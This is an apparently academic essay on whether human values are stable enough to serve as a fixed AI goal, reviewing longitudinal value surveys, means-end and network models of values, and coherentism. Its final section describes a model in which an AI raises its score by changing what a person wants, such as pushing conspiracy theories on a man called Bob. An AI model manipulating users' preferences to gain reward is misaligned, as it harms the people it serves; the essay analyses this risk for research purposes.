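Repeating a case both within a session and across sessions can help separate noise from change. Hardly anyone's values change in twenty minutes, so a person who contradicts herself within a session has probably slipped. Suppose she picks the wrong patient by accident one time in ten. Two of her answers to the same case will disagree when she slips on exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, however far apart they are. If her answers from different sessions disagree 30% of the time, slips can't explain the extra 12 percentage points, so something about her has changed between sessions, though it may only be her mood.

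The figures of 6% to 20% don't separate slips from changes in how people decide, because Keswani and colleagues pooled repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions. They also fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the resulting models for that person would choose the same patient. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. A constant rate of slips would cause as much disagreement after two days as after eight, so the decline suggests that how people decided had changed. But the trend was weak, with a correlation of only −0.12.

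Such a shift doesn't necessarily mean that people's values changed. Participants with fairly consistent answers tended to rely more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Making so many choices may have helped them work out what they thought, or they may have been tired of reading eight facts about every patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the change if people had formed a clearer view, but perhaps not if they were tired. They also argue that we can't tell from the choices which it was.

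Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. Keswani and colleagues compared these scores with the weights they had learned from the choices, and found the largest gap among the people with the most consistent answers. These people had used few facts but said that many had mattered. The difference between groups was barely statistically significant and did not appear when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them. Still, a designer can't assume that people who choose consistently are better at explaining their choices.

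Inconsistent people were also harder for an AI to imitate. When a participant's answers and fitted weights both varied a lot, the models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest participants. Models trained on a single session with one of these inconsistent participants usually became less accurate as the participant made more choices.

Some short-term changes are too regular to be noise. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is close. A man might prefer €110 in 31 days to €100 in 30 days, but prefer €100 today to €110 tomorrow. If he does this every month, his pattern of choices is stable, but a designer still has to decide whether the AI should follow his plan or his choice on the day.

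### Basic values over a decade

Most long-term research on values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values, including benevolence, security, achievement and stimulation, but differ in how much importance they give each one. He arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement side by side and conflicting ones such as security and stimulation on opposite sides.

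Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020 and surveyed them seven times about nine of these values. The rank correlation for a value averaged only 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, but it was still 0.44 over the full 12 years.

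Most of the reshuffling between surveys must have been temporary. If it had been lasting change, the six correlations of about 0.53, one for each interval, would multiply to about 0.02, and people's answers in 2020 would have had almost no relation to those in 2008. The observed correlation between those years was 0.44. To correct roughly for noise in the questionnaire, suppose that hardly anyone really changed between neighbouring surveys, so that 0.53 is the highest correlation the questionnaire could produce. The underlying correlation over 12 years would then be about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. On that estimate, most people kept roughly the same position relative to others, but some moved a long way.

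A designer building a goal system for one woman needs to know whether her own priorities stay in the same order. If everyone came to care much more about security and much less about excitement, she could keep her rank among other people on both values while her own priorities reversed. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. For those born between 1980 and 1992, the median was 0.51.

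This youngest generation also changed the most on average. They came to care more about security, benevolence, independence and the welfare of people in general, and less about power and excitement. Changes were smaller in older generations and negligible in the oldest. However, the youngest group contained only 106 people, and only one item, "an exciting life", measured how much people valued excitement.

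Young people's values can change a lot on average, while those who hold a value more strongly than their peers mostly continue to do so. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. The rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, although the group came to care more about power, other people's welfare, and security and tradition. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports that rank order was also largely stable among 465 pupils aged 15 to 18, who as a group came to care more about nature and power over others, and less about pleasure and excitement.

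Using two German panels that covered 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that all the values they studied kept changing up to the age of 40. This contradicts the view, held by many researchers, that values settle by early adulthood. As people got older, they gave more importance to helping others and to what Schwartz called conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and less to success and power.

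The questions in the larger panel weren't designed for Schwartz's scheme, though. The panel measured conservation by asking people how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. A man who always meant to have children in his thirties might give them a low rating at 21 and a high one at 35 without having changed his plan.

Some of the change also seems to be more than random error. *The Structure of Value Change* brings together four longitudinal studies in which conflicting values tended to move in opposite directions and compatible ones in the same direction. Independent errors on individual questions wouldn't produce that pattern, though a passing mood might, if it made someone more cautious about everything at once.

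*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reports that other people's descriptions of a person's values were at least as stable over three years as the person's own. This counts against the possibility that people give stable answers only because they like to seem consistent, although friends can be slow to notice that someone has changed.

### Risk, patience and trust

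An AI that acts for people also has to know how much risk they will accept and how long they will wait for a reward. In 2015, the economists Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed research on whether such preferences last, and added results from villagers in Paraguay who had played games for money in several years. The villagers' choices in the games had little relation to their own choices years earlier, and for risk the correlation was close to zero. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences, such as trust, were much more stable.

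The villagers' survey answers about other people hardly changed, so it is hard to believe that their attitudes changed as completely as their play in the games implied. The games may have measured confusion as much as preference, and Chuang and Schechter suggested using simpler ones. A designer who relied on the games would have concluded that these people had no lasting preferences, even though the surveys suggested that they did.

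Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's 2018 review of research on risk preferences was more favourable to the idea that they are stable, partly because it used a looser standard. Economists had usually taken stability to mean that a person's willingness to take risks is the same each time it is measured. Schildberg-Hörisch borrowed a standard from personality psychology, which allows everyone's willingness to change as long as people's ranking relative to one another stays roughly the same. Risk preferences are fairly stable by this standard. But people tend to become more cautious as they age, economic crises and natural disasters can have lasting effects on their willingness to take risks, and stress or fear can have brief ones.

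The looser standard may be enough for an economist who wants to know which people are likely to buy insurance, but not for an AI that invests a woman's savings for forty years. The AI has to detect when she becomes more cautious, even if all her friends do too.

### Whether people expect to change

People asked to approve a permanent goal for an AI would have to judge how much they are likely to change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published evidence that people underestimate this. In their studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, some reported how much their values had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much their values would change over the next ten. Forty-year-olds, for example, reported more change since they were thirty than thirty-year-olds expected by forty. Older people reported and expected less change than younger ones,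 but the gap between reported and expected change remained.

Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people seemed to think they had just become who they would always be. In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform now.

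One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality traits, the researchers compared the reported changes with those measured in a survey that had followed Americans for about ten years, and found that they were similar in size. They had no such check for values.

Another objection is that someone who expects to change a lot can still sensibly predict little change. Suppose a woman rates excitement at 50 and knows that in ten years she will rate it at either 40 or 60, with equal chances. Her best single prediction is 50, which looks as if she expects to stay the same, even though she knows her rating will change by 10 points. She has no illusion about how much she will change, but an AI that kept assuming a rating of 50 would still be wrong about her in ten years.

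### Stable adults in a changing society

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, support was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or supporters died and younger people who didn't share their opinion took their place.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned these possibilities into two models of how a person answers the same question at successive times t:

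Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here y is her answer and v is whatever influences it at the time. Under active updating, each influence becomes part of her starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, it wears off and she returns to her baseline, U. If she answers 2 and then 6 on a seven-point scale, active updating predicts 6 next time, while settled dispositions predicts 4, the average, because both answers are equally good evidence about her baseline.

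Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 measures of attitudes and habits, using answers that Americans gave three times over four years. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two surveys. If all these changes were temporary, about half (129) should have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. This is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

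About 40% of the measures showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed very little. The exceptions included opinions on gay rights, which leading politicians were also changing at the time, and habits that other people help to maintain, such as going to church or a bar. On a few questions, including whether people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under seemed to be changing their views.

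In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the same surveys with a different statistical method. A model of settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71% of 536 cases and a model of active updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. They pointed out that people with settled dispositions may still answer differently from one survey to the next, but these changes don't last.

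Neither method can distinguish a temporary change of mind from noise, which makes people appear more settled. The 2020 method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction at once. Four years is also a short time. If a random 1% of people made a lasting change on a question every two years, about 18% would do so at least once within forty years.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) concludes that people change in lasting ways as they go through life, contrary to the view that they stay settled. But it found that these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and that there were large fluctuations from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 survey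 items from five countries, change within individuals was common but generally small.

If adults change so little, most social change has to come from new generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart began arguing in the 1970s that this was happening in Western Europe. He thought that people who grow up with hunger or war prioritize economic and physical security for the rest of their lives, while those who grow up safe and prosperous care more about freedom and self-expression. In the early 1970s, Europeans who put security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by nearly four to one. By 2000 the two groups were nearly equal, largely because younger generations had replaced older ones.

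Stigler and Becker might say that the generations had the same tastes but faced different circumstances, since anyone wants security more when it is scarce. But then people who grew up poor should have changed their priorities when they became better off, and Inglehart found that the differences between generations largely persisted for decades. If tastes are constant, something else that people acquired when young, such as skills, would have to explain this.

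The effects of generation are difficult to separate from those of age. A person's age is the year of the survey minus her year of birth, so a steady trend that looks like ageing could also come from changing times combined with differences between generations. Leijen and colleagues concluded that differences in values between adults of different ages were mainly generational. For example, younger generations cared more about pleasure, but no generation's interest in it changed over the 12 years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same Dutch panel and found that generations differed little and that individuals' values kept changing into late adulthood. They included 10,860 people, whereas Leijen and colleagues included only those who had answered every survey.

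### A goal system for one person or for everyone

If a person's dispositions are settled, a designer should ask her several times and average the answers, because her latest answer contains as much noise as the others. If she is actively updating her views, the designer should give more weight to her latest answer. For most adults and most of the questions in these surveys, averaging would probably work better, and the result might remain accurate for several years. That result would be a riskier basis for a permanent goal, especially if the person is in her twenties.

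A goal system built from everyone could become outdated even if nobody ever changed her mind. Imagine a country of 100 adults:

- Of the 40 older adults, 30 support a ban on something.
- Of the 60 younger adults, 15 support it, which makes 45 supporters in all.
- The older adults die, and 40 new adults take their place, of whom 5 support the ban. There are now 20 supporters.

A machine that adopted the original average would keep giving the ban more than twice as much weight as living people do. If adults rarely change their minds, a fixed goal is easier to justify for a machine that serves one adult than for one that serves humanity. Society would then change mainly as new generations replace older ones, and a permanent goal would give the people alive at the start a lasting say over everyone born later.

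A defender of the fixed core can again attribute differences of opinion between generations to differences in belief. Schwartz's ten values are closer than opinions to what the proposal needs, and he held that people everywhere recognise all ten. Perhaps those ten values are the core, and only the importance people give each one varies.

But an AI can't act on a list alone. It also has to know how much people care about each thing, as with the two walkers and the umbrella. These surveys found that the relative importance of values such as security and freedom varies with age and generation.

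### Four explanations for one changed answer

Suppose a woman deciding who should get a kidney chooses a patient with three children, and when the same case comes up years later, she chooses the patient who has waited longest. She may have learned that a long wait makes a transplant less likely to succeed. She may have matured, and after raising her own children no longer think that parents should come first. A campaign group may have manipulated her by showing her only stories of people who died waiting. Or she may have been tired and chosen by the first fact on the page, which was waiting time. The record of her choices would be identical under all four explanations, so it couldn't show which was true.

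Asking a person again when she is rested could rule out tiredness as the reason her answer changed, provided that she doesn't get tired at the same point in every session. It wouldn't distinguish between the other explanations, because the effects of a good campaign can last as long as those of a good argument. Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting change as updating, even if taking the survey caused it. Conversations with an AI could also cause such changes.

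Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need people's reasons as well as their choices. The woman's reasons would help if she remembered where she had learned about waiting times, but people can also give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they gave her a full and accurate account of both patients' prospects. If she went back to her earlier choice, that would suggest she had lacked information the second time. If she kept her new choice, they still wouldn't know whether she had learned something important from the campaign or whether it had made one kind of suffering easier for her to imagine than another.

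## Values that support one another in loops

A woman who chooses one patient to receive a kidney and later chooses another may still have the same underlying values. That would be easier to believe if everything she wanted came from a few terminal values. A designer could then copy those values and let the machine work out the rest. Critics reply that values depend on one another, so there may be no underlying set to copy.

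### A tree with terminal values at the root

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes how wants lead back to an end. Someone wants chocolate from the supermarket. She has to drive there, so she has to get into her car, and for that she needs her keys. Then she learns that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so she no longer has a reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys.

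Each step is worth something only because of the step after it. If we draw an arrow from each means to its end, her wants form a tree with chocolate at the root. A real person would have several roots, and one errand might serve more than one of them. But in this model, no path of arrows leads back to where it started. If we keep asking her what she wants each thing for, she eventually names something she wants for no further reason. Aristotle thought there must be such an end, because otherwise desire would be empty.

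In the network model, her answers can also return to something she has already mentioned. She might want confidence because it helps her achieve things, and want to achieve things because it gives her confidence.

### Whether to marry

In December 2010, a Less Wrong user commented about getting stuck on this distinction in Yudkowsky's essays. The commenter imagined wanting to marry a boyfriend and also wanting to make him happy. Marriage might make him happy, so one aim could serve the other. But the commenter would still want both if marriage didn't make him happy. If it made him less happy, the commenter would still want both and have to find a compromise.

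The comment then suggested, more boldly, that every value may be instrumental to some other value, and that the values people call terminal may just be those at the edge of whatever part of the network they are thinking about.

The example doesn't support that suggestion. The car keys stopped mattering once the chocolate was gone, but the wish to marry persists when it no longer serves the other aim, as a terminal value would. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong philosophy tutorial, points out that the same thing can be both an end and a means, as when someone wants a dog for its own sake and also for company. The commenter's two aims could both be roots, with a link between them.

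The example shows that a designer can't sort a person's wants into separate lists of means and ends. But to show that there are no root values at all, the commenter would have needed two aims that would each be worthless without the other.

### Asking in both directions

Market researchers often assume that people's aims form a tree. In a technique called laddering, an interviewer starts with something a customer likes about a product and keeps asking why it is important. An airline passenger might start with the type of aircraft, then mention more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem.

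Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) argue in *Means-End Relations* that these interviews may create the tree they appear to find, because the interviewer only asks people to move from means to ends. In a study of how students choose an employer, they asked about every pair of eleven aims in both directions. For example, they asked whether feeling fine was a means to personal development and, separately, whether personal development was a means to feeling fine.

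In a tree of values, a yes to one question should make a yes to the reverse question less likely. Among the 136 students who completed the questions, a yes instead multiplied the odds of a yes to the reverse question by about 3.3 on average. The students differed a lot, however. Of the 126 for whom the researchers could estimate this tendency, 70 leaned towards two-way links and 45 towards one-way links. Employees of a software company also leaned towards two-way links when they answered similar questions about their work.

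The students tended to rate an aim as more important when it had more links to other aims (a correlation of 0.74). Their ratings had almost no correlation with the aim's height in a tree drawn from laddering interviews (−0.09). A designer who looked for a person's most important values at the top of such a tree might therefore choose the wrong ones.

Still, two aims can help cause each other without each being valued for the sake of the other. Confidence in March may help a student do well in May, which may make her more confident in June. These dated events form a sequence rather than a loop, and she might want all of them for the sake of a good life. The survey also didn't ask whether respondents would stop wanting one aim if it no longer helped them achieve the other. In a later version of the work, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and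 Wierenga (2007) concluded that means-end relations are "not necessarily hierarchical" and that researchers should test for a hierarchy before assuming one.

### How a means becomes an end

Loops can start when someone comes to value a means for its own sake. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Allport (1937) described a sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea as much as ever. A mother may look after an unwanted child at first only because she fears the law or the neighbours. She comes to love him, and years later she stands by him even though he is a criminal and the neighbours criticise her for it.

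Allport called this functional autonomy. He thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but that the tie between them becomes "historical, not functional", just as a full-grown tree no longer depends on its seed. He was arguing against psychologists such as William McDougall, who believed that a few inborn instincts supply the energy for everything people do.

McDougall had objected that if practice could turn a means into a motive, people's most practised skills should be their strongest motives, yet people usually walk or get dressed for the sake of something else. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. A learner may be eager to drive, but once she can do it without thinking, she drives to get somewhere. People stay interested in art or science because they never finish perfecting their skill at it.

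This answers McDougall but doesn't predict which means will become ends. Many people do difficult jobs for decades without growing to love them, while others love an activity the first time they try it. Some of Allport's evidence came from animals, such as rats that kept taking a long route to their goal for a while after learning a shorter one, but a rat can have a habit without valuing it.

Functional autonomy, in which a means comes to be valued for its own sake, may only add another value that doesn't rest on any other. A loop forms only if the original aim also comes to depend on the new one. Suppose a woman joins a choir to make friends. After a while, she values her friends partly because they sing with her, and she values singing because it brings them together.

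As an illustration with invented numbers, let x be how much she values her friends and y how much she values singing:

x = 1 + 0.5y

y = 0.5x

Values that support one another in a loop can still have a fixed solution. Suppose a woman's friends are worth x to her and singing is worth y. Her friends are worth 1 for their own sake plus half the value of singing, so x = 1 + 0.5y. Singing has no value of its own and is worth half as much as her friends, so y = 0.5x. Substituting for y gives x = 1 + 0.25x, so x = 4/3 and y = 2/3. If she started with other values and kept adjusting them to fit the equations, she would approach the same answer, because each trip around the loop reduces the error to a quarter of its size.

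This works because the links are weak. If x = a + by and y = cx, where a is the value of her friends for their own sake and the links b and c are positive, then

x = a / (1 − bc)

When bc is less than 1, there is a single sensible answer. When it is 1 or more, each trip around the loop increases both values, and they grow without limit. If her friends had no value of their own (a = 0) and bc were less than 1, friendship and singing would both be worth nothing, because the loop can only increase value that already exists.

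A designer could still misread her values. If he asks how much she cares about each thing, she can truthfully answer 4/3 for her friends and 2/3 for singing. Suppose he installs both numbers as terminal values, and the machine then works out that friends and singing also promote each other. It will count that mutual support twice and arrive at values of about 2.2 for friends and 1.8 for singing. The machine would then value her friends only a quarter more than singing, although she values them twice as much.

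Suppose that over the years singing acquires a value of 1 for its own sake, and she comes to value her friends only because they sing with her. The equations become x = 0.5y and y = 1 + 0.5x, so her friends are worth 2/3 and singing 4/3. A designer could identify friendship as her terminal value when she was younger and singing when she was older. Functional autonomy is therefore better evidence that people lack a stable core of values than that they lack terminal values.

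### Wanting what is available

Habits can sustain themselves in a similar way. Allport described babies who throw down a spoon repeatedly because each throw prompts the next. He thought adults eat three times a day mainly because they expect to, not because physical hunger normally comes at those times. Someone used to the pace of a city may be unable to enjoy a quiet island, even if she needs to be there for her health. She gets restless and returns to the city, where she becomes even more used to being busy.

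People also adapt their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences and named the phenomenon after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. His essay *Sour grapes* (1982) asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if their lack of options has already shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. A utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would still see no harm in keeping them from him, since he doesn't want them.

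The fox in the fable falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and he could correct that belief by tasting one. The case is harder if he knows they are sweet but has stopped wanting them, because learning new facts might not make him want them again.

In the preface to his book *Sour Grapes*, Elster pointed out that people can also choose their own constraints. His example was Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. So people's options shape what they want, which in turn shapes the options they have later.

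Suppose a woman grows up in a town without a university and loses interest in studying. She never looks for a way to leave, so she stays where she can't study. If she had grown up near a university, she might have come to love studying and moved to places where she could continue. In either life, she wants what she can get, and getting it gives her little reason to want anything else.

Adapting can be sensible. A fifty-year-old runner who no longer wants to win an Olympic medal is probably better off, and on reflection she may be glad of the change. But such approval may not be a reliable way to decide whether an AI should respect a new preference. The woman in the town might also approve of her lack of interest in studying, because she judges it by values she formed in the same circumstances.

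### Several stable sets of values

Goetz thought all of a person's values were connected in this way. In his 2010 post, he argued that people have no foundational preferences, only a large network that can settle into any of several stable configurations, depending on the environment. His examples included a Catholic configuration, a Nazi one and a modern, tolerant one. He thought a person in any of them would find its answers obvious and take this as a sign of some underlying principle, when she was really judging some of her values by others.

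Goetz pointed to changing attitudes to violence as historical evidence. In the *Iliad*, the Trojan hero Hector hopes that his son will one day kill an enemy and bring home the bloodstained spoils to please his mother. Few parents today would hope for that. A defender of the fixed core could again attribute the difference to circumstances, since Hector lived where keeping a family safe and respected required killing. Goetz's examples can't rule out this explanation.

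Goetz compared looking for foundational values to looking for the one correct set of axioms in geometry. Mathematicians can often derive the same theorems from different axioms, so they choose which statements to treat as basic partly for convenience. If values were like this, we might explain a woman's honesty by her loyalty to her friends, or her loyalty by her honesty, without changing what she wants. The choice between these explanations would do no harm if a designer copied all her values.

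In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered that replacing one of Euclid's axioms could produce a different, equally consistent geometry. If values work the same way, a person could have ended up with quite different wants without being inconsistent. The designer of a friendly AI couldn't choose between those sets of wants merely for convenience.

Two values are enough to show how this could happen. As another illustration with invented numbers, let s₁ be +1 if a man values peace and −1 if he values glory in war. Let s₂ be +1 if he values forgiveness and −1 if he values revenge. The amount of conflict among his values is

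E = −s₁s₂ − 0.2s₁

E is the energy, as in physics, and lower values mean less conflict. The first term is −1 when he combines peace with forgiveness or glory with revenge, and +1 for the other combinations. The second term makes him lean slightly towards peace, perhaps because people dislike being hit.

| His values | s₁ | s₂ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and forgiveness | +1 | +1 | −1.2 |
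| Glory and revenge | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Peace and revenge | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Glory and forgiveness | −1 | +1 | 1.2 |

Suppose he changes one value at a time, and only if this reduces the conflict. If he values peace and forgiveness, changing either one raises the energy from −1.2 to at least 0.8, so he keeps both. If he values glory and revenge, changing either one raises it from −0.8 to at least 0.8, so he keeps those as well. Which pair he has depends on his history. If he starts with peace and revenge, giving up either one reduces the conflict, so the outcome depends on which he reconsiders first.

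An argument would make a man who values glory and revenge give up glory only if it raised his leaning towards peace from 0.2 to more than 1. He would then give up revenge too. If he later forgot the argument and his leaning fell back to 0.2, he would still value peace and forgiveness. Two men could therefore have the same leaning and the same links between their values but hold opposite values, because one of them once heard a strong enough argument.

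Psychologists use formulas like this to study attitudes. *Toward a formalized account of attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and Van Harreveld, 2016) treats an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that influence one another. For example, believing that snakes are dangerous makes a person afraid of them. The formula for peace and forgiveness is a small case of the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics* explains that low-energy states in this model are more probable, but higher-energy states can still occur.

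Random changes can therefore weaken the effect of history. If the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−E), then in the long run the man would value peace and forgiveness about 53% of the time, and glory and revenge about 35% of the time, whatever values he started with. With much less randomness, he might keep his original values for life.

*Unfreezing attitudes* describes a related model in which new information gradually shifts people's opinions on topics that don't involve them much. When they are highly involved, their opinions fall into distinct states and take more information to change. If values work the same way, a person's history may matter most for the values she cares about most.

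The links may also change over time. *The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* adds Hebbian learning, a rule from neural networks that strengthens links between things that are active together. If years of valuing glory and revenge doubled the strength of the link between them, an argument would have to raise the man's leaning towards peace above 2, instead of 1, to change his mind.

These models are only weak evidence about people's deepest values, because they describe attitudes to particular things. *The relation between structure and dynamics in psychological networks of attitudes* questions whether a fixed network map of someone's attitude reveals how it would change if one part were disturbed. A designer would need to know how values change in this way before trusting a machine to predict how a person would respond to a new argument.

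### Ranking whole outcomes

Another reader answered the December 2010 comment by starting with outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does. A person can imagine all possible futures and choose the one she prefers, without arranging her values in a hierarchy. On this view, her ranking of futures contains her terminal values, and the things she does to reach her preferred future are instrumental.

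Suppose a woman deciding whether to marry her partner gives these utilities to the four possible outcomes:

| | He is happy | He is unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| They marry | 10 | 3 |
| They don't marry | 5 | 0 |

His happiness adds 7 if they marry and 5 if they don't, so each aim makes the other more valuable. The utility function includes this effect without treating either aim as more fundamental. She can also use it to decide how to compromise. If he would certainly be happy without marrying her, she should marry him only if the chance that he would be happy married to her is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

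The original commenter accepted most of this reply but doubted that a mind with limited powers could always work out such a ranking. They also thought that people often mistake a means for an end because they haven't thought enough about what it is for.

The reply shows that a network without roots can still have a utility function at a given time. But the network lacks one advantage of the tree, which is that a designer would need to find only a few terminal values. If twenty features of the future matter to someone, twenty numbers are enough when the features' values add up, but the designer may need a separate number for each of more than a million combinations when every feature can affect the value of every other.

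The reply also allows a person's ranking to depend on their history. A man who values peace and forgiveness might prefer a treaty to a victory, but he might have preferred the victory if he had come to value glory and revenge. Either ranking could satisfy all the axioms, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them, just as it gave none for choosing between the walker's utility functions at thirty and at sixty.

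Peace and forgiveness have the lowest energy, but energy measures conflict among the man's values, not how much he likes the result. If he values glory and revenge, he may regard peace as dishonourable, even though he would feel less conflict once he had accepted it. A designer who chooses the lowest energy for him has to assume that less conflict makes for better values. That assumption does not settle whether he would choose peace himself after enough reflection.

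### Mutual support as justification

If a person's values depend on one another, she may seem to have no good reason for any of them. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about beliefs. If someone keeps giving reasons for her reasons, she must stop somewhere, go on forever or return to a reason she has already given. Foundationalists think that some beliefs are justified without support from others and that the rest depend on these. Coherentists think that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together well, without any foundation.

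In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how rules of reasoning and the conclusions they lead to can support each other. We reject a rule if it leads to conclusions we refuse to accept, and we reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls later applied the same method to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium. Someone who uses the method might give up a general principle because of its consequences in a particular case, or change her mind about the case because of the principle.

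A common objection is that too many systems are coherent. A well-written novel may be as consistent as a true history. In 1985, Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, replied that a system of beliefs about the world must also take account of observations, which people don't simply choose. If two coherent theories predict different things, an experiment may show which is wrong.

Scientists can test their network of beliefs against the world, but Goetz thought values were different. He thought we could check claims about what a particular person values now against her behaviour, but that unless there were absolute values, one value system could only be more consistent than another, not more correct.

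One might reply that pain, pleasure and people's strong reactions to particular cases constrain values the way observations constrain beliefs. Goetz accepted that nearly everyone thinks pain is bad. But he thought disputes about values were rarely about sensations, and that nobody would devote her life to building a friendly AI just to ensure that beings in a million years still enjoyed chocolate.

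In the example of peace and glory, the outcome depends on how strong these reactions are. With a leaning of 0.2 towards peace, both pairs of values are stable. If the leaning were greater than 1, every starting point would lead to peace and forgiveness, even though the values would still support each other. So people with very different histories could end up with the same values if their shared reactions were strong enough compared with the links between their values. Goetz's argument requires these reactions to be fairly weak, but he doesn't measure them in his examples.

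Under coherentism, a person can keep her values even if she can't trace them to a foundation. The same is true of the man who values glory and revenge, so a designer who wants to serve him as he is must copy his present values as well as the leanings they grew from. If the designer installed only his slight leaning towards peace, the machine would pursue peace and forgiveness, which he doesn't want.

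## What happens when the AI can change the preferences it serves

Arguments, habits and circumstances all change what people want, and a designer's questions can too. An AI that serves someone for years would also influence her, but unlike these other influences, it might score higher by changing what she wants. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, the AI altered its programmer to want something easy to supply. Carroll and colleagues built a general model of such cases, which can help determine when influencing people would raise the AI's score and whether a fixed set of preferences would prevent that influence.

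### A reward function for each state of mind

Engineers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the machine can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The machine looks for the policy with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta). This covers everything about her mind that affects how she would score the AI's behaviour. Each cognitive state has its own reward function:

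R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens to her in another. For example, a sober woman might object to anyone serving her a sixth drink later, even if she would want it by then.

Because θ includes beliefs and moods, a change in θ isn't always a change in values. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast will score a second one low. A defender of the fixed core might say that all the changes in the model are of this kind. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward. But existing methods for learning reward functions mix the two, and separating them requires normative assumptions, as it did for the tea drinker.

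A policy is optimal for a given cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. When one policy is optimal for all of them, the designer doesn't have to decide which preferences count.

### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind. The original Bob rates each step when the AI shows him the theories at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at 100.

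Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he still has his original preferences when the AI shows it to him. Each later one scores 100. If we take doing nothing to be worth 0 to the original Bob, the totals are:

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
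| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

Over H steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), which is positive whenever H is more than 2. Influencing him can still score higher if doing nothing is worth more than 0. For example, if Bob gave 10 points to each step at which the AI left him alone, doing nothing for three steps would score 30, while influencing him would score 100.

The AI converts Bob without being told to, because his later enthusiasm makes up for his earlier disgust. If the original Bob scored all three steps, including those after his conversion, the total would be −300, whereas the converted Bob's scores would total 300. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories and the converted Bob wants it always to, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

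Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases with two possible cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best average score per step is higher after a change to the second state than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. A large initial loss only delays the net gain. If changing someone loses 10,000 points but raises her later scores by 1 point a step, an AI that makes 50 choices a day for her will make up the loss in 200 days. But the theorem is about optimal policies, and a real system might never discover that it could gain by changing her.

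### Comparing scores given at different times

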